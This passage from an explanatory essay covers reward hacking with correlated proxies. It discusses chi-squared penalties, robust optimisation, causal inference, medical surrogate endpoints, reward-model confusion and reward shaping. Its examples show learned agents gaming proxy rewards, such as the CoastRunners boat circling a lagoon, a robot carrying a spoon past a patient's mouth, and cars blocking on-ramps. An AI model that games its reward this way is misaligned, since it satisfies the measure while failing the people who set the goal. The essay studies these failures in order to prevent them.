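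One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a learner trained to maximize average speed parks its cars across the motorway on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic moving freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so records of their driving did not show that average speed could rise this way.

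The remedy is to make unfamiliar behaviour expensive. For any policy that does nothing the reference policy never does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) × { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ_P − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) }

The left side is the improvement in the true objective, which the designer can't see. The right side contains only things she can estimate: the improvement in the proxy, the correlation, and χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how far the learner's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. It is calculated by dividing how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the learner by how often it occurs under the reference policy, subtracting one, and averaging over the learner's own behaviour. The learner trains on the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_P √(1 − ρ²) times the square root of χ², so the penalty is heavier when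 the correlation is weaker.

With the homework numbers, the guarantee is that V rises by at least the rise in T minus √χ². This assumes that x and y follow normal distributions and that the boy can change their averages but not their spread. One hour of copying raises T by 3, but √χ² is about 90, because a y of 3 was three standard deviations above the average in last year's class, so the penalty far outweighs the gain in T. He maximises the penalised reward by adding 1.9 pages of working and 0.5 of copying. T then rises by 2.4 and √χ² is 1.4, so V is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.9. It actually rises by 1.9.

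This also answers Baker's objection to relying on correlations. If last year's pupils had almost never copied, the correlation would have been 0.999 and the penalty's multiplier much smaller. But three pages of copying would then have been 30 standard deviations from the mean, making χ² enormous. A correlation protects a learner only if the learner stays within the range where the correlation was measured.

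### Why chi-squared, and what the experiments found

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually already penalise departures from a reference policy. They base the penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the same kind of ratio, and apply it to the probabilities of the learner's actions in each situation it meets. Laidlaw and colleagues change both the divergence and the probabilities it is applied to.

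Laidlaw and colleagues compare whole distributions of situations and actions, because small changes in action can add up. In their clearest example, a program controls the insulin of a simulated diabetes patient. The true objective is the patient's health, but the proxy puts most weight on the cost of insulin. A learner that gives very slightly less insulin at each step hardly differs from the reference policy in its actions, but over time the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. This barely raises a penalty based on differences in actions, but greatly raises one based on differences in how often each glucose level occurs. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs.

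Chi-squared divergence is used here because it reacts much more strongly than KL divergence to behaviour that is rare in the reference policy. If the learner does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy did, that behaviour counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. A learner under a KL penalty can therefore still benefit from a few very unusual actions if their reward is high enough. Chi-squared divergence also appears in the theory of success conditioning, where a policy learns by imitating only the attempts that succeeded.

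Nobody can count these frequencies exactly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the reference policy's. They tested the penalties on five tasks, including traffic and glucose. The third was a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the fourth, a robot on a small grid waters tomatoes but can also earn the proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth was a language-model task, with a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the true objective. The table gives the median score on the true objective over five training runs, and higher is better.

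| Task | Reference policy | Proxy reward alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
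| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, the learner did worse than the reference policy on all five tasks, even though every proxy was positively correlated with the true objective at the start. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic task and none in the glucose task. With the chi-squared penalty, the learner beat the reference policy on every task. The advantage was small for language models, where a chatbot's reply counts as a single action. Comparing actions is then equivalent to comparing whole distributions, so only the switch from KL to chi-squared made a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two comparisons to differ once developers trained models over long conversations or with tools.

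These scores are somewhat higher than a designer should expect in practice. For each kind of penalty, the table shows the strength that did best on the true objective, and a designer who needs a proxy usually can't measure the true objective well enough to find that strength.

### Preparing for the worst reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from the same definition and aim for a stronger kind of safety. Many true rewards can have the same correlation with a given proxy under the reference policy, so the learner trains to do as well as possible under whichever of those rewards is worst for its policy.

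This sounds like an endless contest, but the opponent's best choice has an exact formula, which leaves a single expression for the learner to maximise. Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let m be the learner's average score on it. The learner maximises

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²)

The main change from Laidlaw and colleagues' version is the m² inside the second root. Raising the proxy requires some movement away from the reference policy, and the new formula doesn't penalize that movement. It penalizes only the rest, which could lower the true reward without changing the proxy. The difference is slight in the homework example, where the boy gains 1.8 in V instead of 1.9 and the guaranteed gain rises from 0.9 to 1.0.

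Liu and colleagues ran the method on the same five tasks. It had better worst-case scores than the earlier method and was competitive on the true objective. They also found that the classifier in the earlier experiments had received too little training, so learners still reached situations that the reference policy never did. Training the classifier more reduced this considerably and made even the earlier method more robust.

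Guarding against every conceivable reward can make a learner too cautious, because some of the rewards the opponent picks are absurd. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version for designers who know which features matter but are unsure of their weights. In this version, the opponent can choose only weighted sums of those features. The weights that hurt a policy most also show the designer where the proxy is easiest to exploit. But when the true reward depended on a feature the designer had left out, this version's performance dropped, while the general version's hardly changed.

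Either way, the designer must choose ρ, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If ρ is too high, the true reward may fall outside the set of rewards the learner was trained to handle, and if it is too low, the learned policy stays too close to the reference policy.

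### The improvement forgone

The biggest drawback of staying close to last year's experience is that the learner misses out on improvement. The boy under the chi-squared penalty used about two of his ten hours and gained 1.9, when ten hours of honest work would have gained 10. The penalty doesn't distinguish honest work from copying. Ten extra pages of working were as far outside last year's experience as five extra pages of copying, so √χ² is roughly 270,000 for both.

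How much this matters varies a lot between tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalised learner achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true objective in the traffic and glucose tasks, but 11% in the pandemic simulator. The reference policy there scored −12.26 and a much better policy scored −2.65, but the learner could not rely on a proxy that ignored political costs to find it.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure any improvement. If the right-hand side of the formula is above zero, the true objective has gone up, but sometimes no policy makes the right-hand side positive. For an action that the reference policy never took, χ² is infinite, so the formula guarantees nothing. That rules out the on-ramp trick, along with any good method that no one has tried yet. The penalty therefore suits a designer who has observed good performers and wants something a little better. If last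 year's whole class studied badly, the penalty will keep her son's study habits close to theirs.

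## How can you tell a trait that causes success from one that accompanies it?

The surest way is to change the trait and see whether success changes too. A designer who can't do that has to find a case where something else changed the trait, or rely on knowledge of how the task works. Records of who had the trait and who succeeded are rarely enough by themselves, however many there are.

Suppose a teacher notices that pupils who skip the easy exercises at the start of each chapter pass more often than those who do them. She then looks up how strong each pupil was at the start of the year.

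| Start of year | Skipped the exercises | Of these, passed | Did the exercises | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Weak | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 59 (59%) |

Among strong pupils, those who skipped did slightly worse than those who didn't, and among weak pupils they did much worse. Skipping looks good overall only because most skippers were strong pupils, who usually pass anyway.

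The 78% is P(pass | skip), but a reward designer needs P(pass | do(skip)), the pass rate if somebody made every pupil skip. The *do-operator*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, does the same job as the superscript in Yᵃ⁼¹. To calculate this second rate, the teacher weights strong and weak pupils by their shares of the whole school, which are half each, instead of their shares among the skippers:

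P(pass | do(skip)) = ½ × 90% + ½ × 30% = 60%

P(pass | do(exercises)) = ½ × 95% + ½ × 50% = 72.5%

So skippers pass more often by 19 points, but making everyone skip would give a pass rate 12.5 points lower than making everyone do the exercises. In general, if c stands for the confounder,

P(success | do(trait)) = Σ P(success | trait, c) × P(c)

with the sum running over all values of c. This works only if c covers every confounder and leaves out colliders and results of the trait.

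If the school had never recorded how strong its pupils were, records of another 200,000 pupils would not help. The teacher would estimate the 78% and 59% more precisely but still reach the wrong conclusion. A school where skipping really raised the pass rate from 59% to 78% would produce the same records of skipping and passing. She needs a different kind of information, such as last year's marks.

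### When a good predictor makes a bad target

Designers often choose traits by how well they predict success. This can favour the results of success over its causes, as a small model from Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, shows. Let X be how much a pupil practises, Y how well he understands the subject, and Z how often classmates ask to borrow his homework:

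X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = Y + U₃

The U terms are independent random influences, each with a variance of 1. Understanding has a correlation of 0.71 with practice and 0.82 with requests for homework. A designer looking for the single best predictor would pick the requests, because they reflect everything that goes into understanding, including the unmeasured influences in U₂. If she used both traits, the best prediction would be ½X + ½Z. Both weights are wrong for a reward, because one more unit of practice raises understanding by 1, while one more unit of requests raises it by 0.

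Miller and colleagues use the same model to show that rewarding a trait that doesn't cause success can sometimes work. If the easiest way for a boy to attract requests is to get good at mathematics, rewarding him for requests will make him practise. If handing out sweets is easier, he will do that instead. So the designer needs to know how hard each change would be for the learner as well as what it would cause.

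### Why designing good incentives takes causal knowledge

The main result in the same paper concerns people who adapt to a decision rule. Suppose a software company screens applicants by how much they contribute to open-source projects, whose code is public. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages them to improve. If better engineers just tend to contribute more, the company will get more contributions and the same engineers. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f produces as

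I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality the company cares about. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise they say that it encourages *gaming*.

They then imagine a procedure for designing incentives. It takes the joint distribution of all the variables and the cost of changing each one, and it either returns a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that no such rule exists. Anyone who had this procedure could use it to discover which variables cause which:

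1. Take two variables, A and B, that have a direct causal link whose direction is unknown.
2. Tell the procedure that B is the quality to improve. Set the costs so that people can change A for free, while changing anything else costs more than the rule could ever repay.
3. If A causes B, some change to A will raise B, so the procedure must return a rule.
4. If B causes A, no change to A can affect B, so the procedure must report failure.
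5. Repeat this for every linked pair.

Observational data generally can't settle the direction of every link. It follows that no procedure can reliably design good incentives from observational data alone.

The proof assumes that the designer knows which variables are linked, that causation never runs in a loop, and that the random influences on different variables are independent, which rules out hidden confounders. The variables must also stay within fixed limits, and people must respond at least roughly in their own interest. Finally, it must always be possible to raise the average of an effect by changing its cause. Miller and colleagues prove that this last condition holds for a broad class of models, but they give an exception in which Y equals X multiplied by a random number that averages zero. Raising X then makes Y more variable without raising its average, which is how risk-taking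 worked among the 100,000 performers.

The theorem is about a procedure that always gives the right answer, so a designer with one task might still pick a good reward by luck, though she wouldn't know that she had. Miller and colleagues argue that the causal information has to come from somewhere, not that the problem is too hard to compute. One possible source is how people respond to the rule itself. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) get around the result by letting the decision-maker try a series of rules and observe the responses, which amounts to running experiments.

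### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the best-documented record of this problem. Waiting for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often judge a drug by a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy reward that can be measured earlier or more easily than the outcome they care about.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Maloney's 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that several studies had found that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well their hearts pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

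The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave patients one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), and only those patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate, the number of extra beats, in everyone who took part in the main comparison.

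After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. A second trial tested the third drug, moricizine, and also stopped early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

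The drugs that suppressed patients' extra heartbeats killed people, but ordinary patient records would have suggested that the drugs helped. In the two trials together, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% less risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, because ease of suppression was a sign of a healthier patient.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. CAST doesn't prove that extra beats are harmless, because the drugs may have done harm in some other way that outweighed any benefit from suppression. The investigators could not identify the mechanism. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another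 class of heart drug, had improved survival in such patients, apparently for reasons other than suppression. The effect of setting a trait can therefore depend on how it is set, and a reward leaves the method to the learner. The designer therefore needs to know P(success | do(reward for the trait)).

### What makes a surrogate trustworthy?

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test in 1989. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out its four criteria:

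- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. Encainide and flecainide met the first three but could not have met this one. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing arrhythmias, fewer patients taking them would have died.

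Even a surrogate that meets all four criteria may not lie on the causal path. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is also different from holding the surrogate fixed by experiment. A surrogate may pass for one treatment and fail for another. To apply the criteria, researchers also need a trial that measured the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

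Some surrogates do pass. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* used a large randomised trial to test whether results at two or three years could stand in for survival at five. One candidate, progression-free survival, meant that the patient was alive and the cancer had not returned or grown. It predicted five-year survival, and once the researchers accounted for it, the treatment had no significant further effect. But failing to find a remaining effect doesn't prove there is none, and some of the agreement is built in because early deaths count in both measures. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* reaches a similar conclusion about multiple sclerosis, where relapses in the first year of treatment with the drug natalizumab stood in for lasting disability at two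 years.

These successes differ from the heart drugs in that a growing tumour or a relapse is part of how the disease does harm, whereas extra heartbeats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart.

### When a program picks the traits

A designer can also leave the choice of traits to a program. She shows a judge pairs of performances, asks which is better, and trains a *reward model* to predict the answers. The model gives each performance a score r, and the usual assumption is that the judge prefers B to A with probability

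e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Nothing in this training separates causes from companions. Any feature that helps to predict the judge's choices will do.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. In the others, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a patient's arm. Because the true objective was known, a program could label any number of pairs with perfect consistency. The researchers trained reward models on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, then trained a robot on each reward. The table compares the success rates of these robots with those of robots trained on the true objective.

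| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly (largest data set) | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success, true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models predicted success well, but most worked terribly as training targets. The robots had learned to get high scores, since the reward models rated their bad behaviour above that of the successful robots. The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data, but a spinning arm reaches speeds that the data never contained.

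The feeding robot made a subtler mistake. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back nearly always brought it closer. The reward model learned to favour moving back, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant features helped the reaching arm greatly but didn't fix this mistake, because the spoon's position is relevant to feeding.

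Tien and colleagues tried several other remedies. Neither larger reward models nor new comparisons collected over 50 rounds as the robot learned reliably helped. They also penalised behaviour unlike the training data, using a classifier trained beforehand and then left unchanged, but the results got worse, apparently because the robot exploited the classifier's errors too. High accuracy didn't guarantee good behaviour, since one model that correctly predicted 99.5% of held-out choices produced worse behaviour than another that predicted 98.5%. The method did better with a simulated running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. With the most data, the reward model correctly scored the good runner above the one trained on the learned reward.

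Later theory helps explain the gap. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with a low enough average error guarantees good behaviour. But for any fixed error, some realistic sets of training data still allow a very bad policy, because optimisation takes the learner to situations that were rare in the data. Similar problems remain when the designer adds the usual penalties for departing from a reference policy.

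Reward models for text can fail in a related way. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) built a judge that preferred answers according to two scores, one for truthfulness and one for following instructions. They varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in training, then tested the reward models on answers where the correlation was negative. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on those answers fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on answers like the training ones fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing on those alone would have missed most of the decline. In the full data set they drew on, the two scores had a correlation of 0.63.

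Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also found confounding by the judges' aims. People checking whether a chatbot is harmful ask different questions from people who want its help, and they judge the answers differently. When a judge's aim completely determined the type of question, all three reward models they tried fell below 55% accuracy, little better than chance, on the combinations of aim and question type missing from training.

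Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't show which trait causes success. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the judge always preferred a robot that picked up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model was right 98% of the time on pairs like these, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the standard methods. Telling the model the judge's reason, that the cube was larger, did help. The method splits the model's internal description of each performance into a part that matches the stated reason and a part that doesn't, then makes the first part account for the preference. With 2,000 comparisons, accuracy after the swap reached 91%, or 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons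 came with reasons. The robots were simulated, and the reasons came from a program and were always true, so human explanations would probably help less.

### Ways to test a trait

Randomly changing the trait is the most reliable test because it breaks the trait's link with every confounder, including those nobody has thought of. The tester must be able to change the trait, measure the true outcome, and find enough cases. The teacher who wanted to test skipping would need roughly 220 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 12.5-point difference, but her whole school has 200. Testing programs is usually much easier. A designer can train some learners with the extra reward and some without, then score them all on the true objective, as OpenAI did on a small scale with Dota 2. This is better than setting the trait by hand because it also shows how the learner raises the trait.

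Even a clean experiment tests only the cases and range it includes, so a reward that passes a short trial may still fail with more training. People also apply results beyond the cases tested. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors extended the warning from CAST to patients with many other heart conditions, although the trial enrolled only survivors of heart attacks.

If the designer can't run an experiment, she can look for a *natural experiment*, in which something unrelated to success has changed the trait. Suppose a printer's error leaves the easy exercises out of some textbooks, and the school hands these out at random. In the classes that get them, skipping rises from 50% to 70%, by the same amount among strong and weak pupils, and the pass rate falls from 68.5% to 66%. Dividing the change in passing by the change in skipping gives

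−2.5 / 0.2 = −12.5 points

which is the right answer, and the teacher never needed to know who was strong. Statisticians call the misprint an *instrumental variable*. But it must affect marks only through skipping, and records can't fully confirm that it does. If the same books also lacked the answers at the back, the calculation would blame skipping for both faults. The lotteries for New York's small schools had this limitation as a test of size. The result also applies only to those whose behaviour changed. If the misprint had affected mainly weak pupils, the estimate would have been closer to −20. Good instruments are rare, but changes in a scoring rule can sometimes serve as one, an approach that AIhub's *Strategic instrumental variable regression* (2021) describes for lending, education and employment.

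A third approach is to compare several settings and keep the traits whose relationship with success stays the same. In a second school, strong and weak pupils might be equally likely to skip the easy exercises. Skippers there would pass 60% of the time and the others 72.5%, the reverse of the pattern in the first school and a sign that something else was involved. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested reward models on picking the odd one out of five foods. A model trained only on sets with four fruits and one other food could succeed by learning "not a fruit", and models trained this way often did no better than chance on other sets. A model that also saw unlabelled examples from the new category, and had to represent both categories alike, learned the intended rule. Hwang and colleagues also trained the ordinary model on four tasks, with the larger cube red in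 two and blue in two, which raised its accuracy on the picking task after the swap from 54% to 71%.

This test only works if the misleading pattern changes between settings. If strong pupils skip the easy exercises in every school, the pattern will look stable. The test can also reject a real cause whose effect varies between settings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a short story.

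Finally, the designer can ask someone who understands the task. This takes little effort, needs no new data, and quickly rules out violin lessons. Expert knowledge is also needed to decide what to adjust for and whether an instrument is valid. But experts' mistakes are hard to notice. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) relies on a list of the qualities that make an answer good, and its mathematical justification assumes that none of the irrelevant traits results from a relevant one. Length probably breaks that assumption, because a complete answer usually has to be longer. The doctors who prescribed encainide were also experts, with a plausible mechanism and years of consistent data, until a randomised trial showed that they were wrong.

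## What happened when game programs were rewarded for what good players do?

Games are a good place to test rewards for traits because the true objective is clear, there are large records of expert play, and a program can play thousands of games to check whether a reward helps. In 1950, before any computer could play a full game of chess, researchers were already looking for the traits of winning positions.

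A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it searches a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. It scores them with an *evaluation function*, usually a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. The score works much like a proxy reward, because the program chooses the move that leads to the highest score. The mathematician Claude Shannon suggested fifteen features. Eliot Slater, a British psychiatrist, thought that far fewer would be enough, and that much of what chess players call strategy amounted to *mobility*, the number of legal moves a player has.

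To test this, Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, went through the records of master tournaments. In 78 games that one side had won by move 40, the eventual winners had more legal moves than the losers, and their lead grew as the game went on. He then took 380 games in which neither side had won any material by move 20. For each level of mobility he calculated the share of games White won minus the share Black won, which can range from −1 to +1. The results lay close to a straight line:

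average result = 0.086 + 1.658 M

M is White's advantage in mobility, also on a scale from −1 to +1. When M was 0.1, the average result was 0.25, almost the same as when White was a pawn ahead (0.27).

However, mobility predicted the results of single games poorly. Random guesses about who would win, lose or draw earned 89 penalty points per hundred games, which fits a scale that gives one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking it for a loss. Ranking the games by mobility cut this to 63, and adding material cut it to 55. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because masters often fail to win positions they should have won. Slater concluded that a program might play tolerably well if it dealt with immediate threats and maximised its lead in mobility over a series of moves.

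### Shirts in the wash

When Slater presented his paper at a symposium in London, several members of the audience had doubts. *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* records comments by MacDonald, Stumpers and Alan Turing, whose criticism was the strongest. Turing agreed that mobility is a useful measure of who is ahead "in normal play", but said it didn't follow that a player should try to maximise it. He compared this to studying the laundry of men in various positions and concluding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a large number of shirts to the wash each week.

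Masters get mobility as a by-product of putting their pieces on good squares. A program rewarded for mobility itself can get it more quickly in other ways. A queen in the middle of an empty board has 27 moves, while a knight has at most eight, so the program would probably bring its queen out early. Its opponent could then develop one piece after another by attacking the queen.

Slater took Turing to mean that strategic advantage produces mobility, not the reverse. He replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of an advantage. This is decent evidence against reverse causation, but it doesn't rule out a confounder, since a stronger player's plan might free his pieces first and win the game later for some other reason.

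Neither man had tested the idea by experiment, though Turing recommended an easy way to do it. Anyone could write down exact rules for choosing a move and then follow them with a board and a pencil, which he called a "paper machine". The statistician I. J. Good also thought that mobility was not enough. He suggested that a program first work through the checks, captures and other forcing moves, and count mobility only in the quiet positions at the end. Later chess programs used mobility in roughly this way, as one feature among many.

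### Agreeing with grandmasters

Hartmann (1987) ran a better study, which included more features and compared winners with losers. He averaged ten common features separately for the two sides, using 62,965 positions from grandmaster games. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004) reports that Hartmann's work found material mattered most, the other features together contributed about as much as material alone, and a lead of one and a half pawns was decisive. Hartmann thought the comparison could show which features were relevant but not how much weight each should get.

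Comparing experts only with one another also misses the skills they all share, as with March's school superintendents. For example, hardly any grandmasters leave a queen where an opponent can simply take it, but a program has to learn not to.

The developers of Deep Thought, the forerunner of the Deep Blue program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used grandmaster games to set the program's weights. They took the winners' moves from 868 games and adjusted about a hundred weights so that the program would prefer those moves to the other legal ones. But Gomboc and colleagues report that the team found agreeing with grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing better. As in the homework example, the proxy kept improving after the true objective had stopped. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of adjustment, while agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until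 round 20 or 30.

One reason is that agreement counts every move equally. A program that matches the grandmaster on 39 moves out of 40 but gives away its queen on the other scores 97.5% and loses the game. Some features also appeared so rarely in the games that their weights were largely guesswork. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* notes that when the same method was applied to the draughts program Chinook, the resulting weights didn't perform as well as those set by hand.

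Setting the weights by results worked better. Gomboc and colleagues describe an experiment by Beal and Smith in which a chess program learned the values of the pieces by playing against itself. Five separate runs produced five sets of values, and each won a match against a version using the values in most introductory books. Another program, KnightCap, kept a list of human features but learned their weights by playing people online, and rose from beginner to strong master. It started from sensible piece values, which its developers thought had helped. DeepMind then dropped the human features. Graepel, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero, which was given only the rules, learned its own evaluation by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

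So chess players' knowledge was a useful starting point, provided that something else corrected it. Chess programs also had a safeguard in how they used the evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is. They applied it only at the end of each line of moves they considered, without adding up the scores over the whole game. A reinforcement learner does add up its rewards, so if a trait earns a reward every time it appears, the learner can collect that reward repeatedly.

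### Circling for points

Lecture slides on shaping from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer. Its designer wants goals, but beginners rarely score, so the robot is also rewarded for reaching the ball. Good players touch the ball a lot, but the robot learns to "vibrate" against it, touching it continually without ever trying to score. If a goal is worth 5 and ends the game, each touch is worth 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then touching the ball at every step forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, twice as much as scoring immediately.

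In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem with a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, since part of every circle leads towards the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to four positions in a row with the goal beyond the last. The bicycle gets 100 points for the step that reaches the goal and loses 1 point for every other step, but each step forward between positions also earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and then back therefore gains 2 points and loses 1. If the bicycle repeats this long enough, it collects more than the 106 points it would get by going straight to the goal.

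OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players race other boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along it. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race and assumed that the game's score would reflect this. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players, which was also more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

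OpenAI hadn't needed to study good racers and list their traits, because the game's makers had already turned one trait, hitting targets, into a score. The targets lay along the route, so people who were trying to win generally hit them when they raced well. Almost no human player would have spent a race in the lagoon, so the problem didn't show up in ordinary scores.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

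Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without creating loops like these. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising situations. When the learner moves from s to s′, she adds to its ordinary reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gets paid when the potential rises and has to pay when it falls. To see what this adds up to over a whole run, call the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discount each payment as usual:

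[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). They cancel, and so does every other potential between the first and the last. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. If the run does end, the designer sets the potential of the final situation to zero. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total, which depends only on where the learner started. It changes the return of every policy from that starting point by the same amount, so the best policy is still best and the others keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward has this guarantee.

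In Klassen's bicycle example, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. If the bicycle goes two steps forward and two steps back, the added rewards are 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0, and it loses 1 for each of the four steps, so it no longer gains anything by going round in circles.

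With discounting, individual added rewards can look wrong even though their total is right. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A learner that stands still 10 metres away receives −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 at every step, which comes to a discounted total of 10 over an endless run. But a learner that goes to the goal from there also collects 10 in added rewards, plus the reward for arriving.

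The rule about the final situation is just as important. Suppose the parent who pays a pound per page says she is paying for progress, with the number of pages written so far as the potential. Her son's pile of notes never shrinks, so he never has to pay anything back. To make the scheme harmless, she would have to take back all the money on the day of the exam. The payments would then be a loan, and he would no longer make money by copying the textbook.

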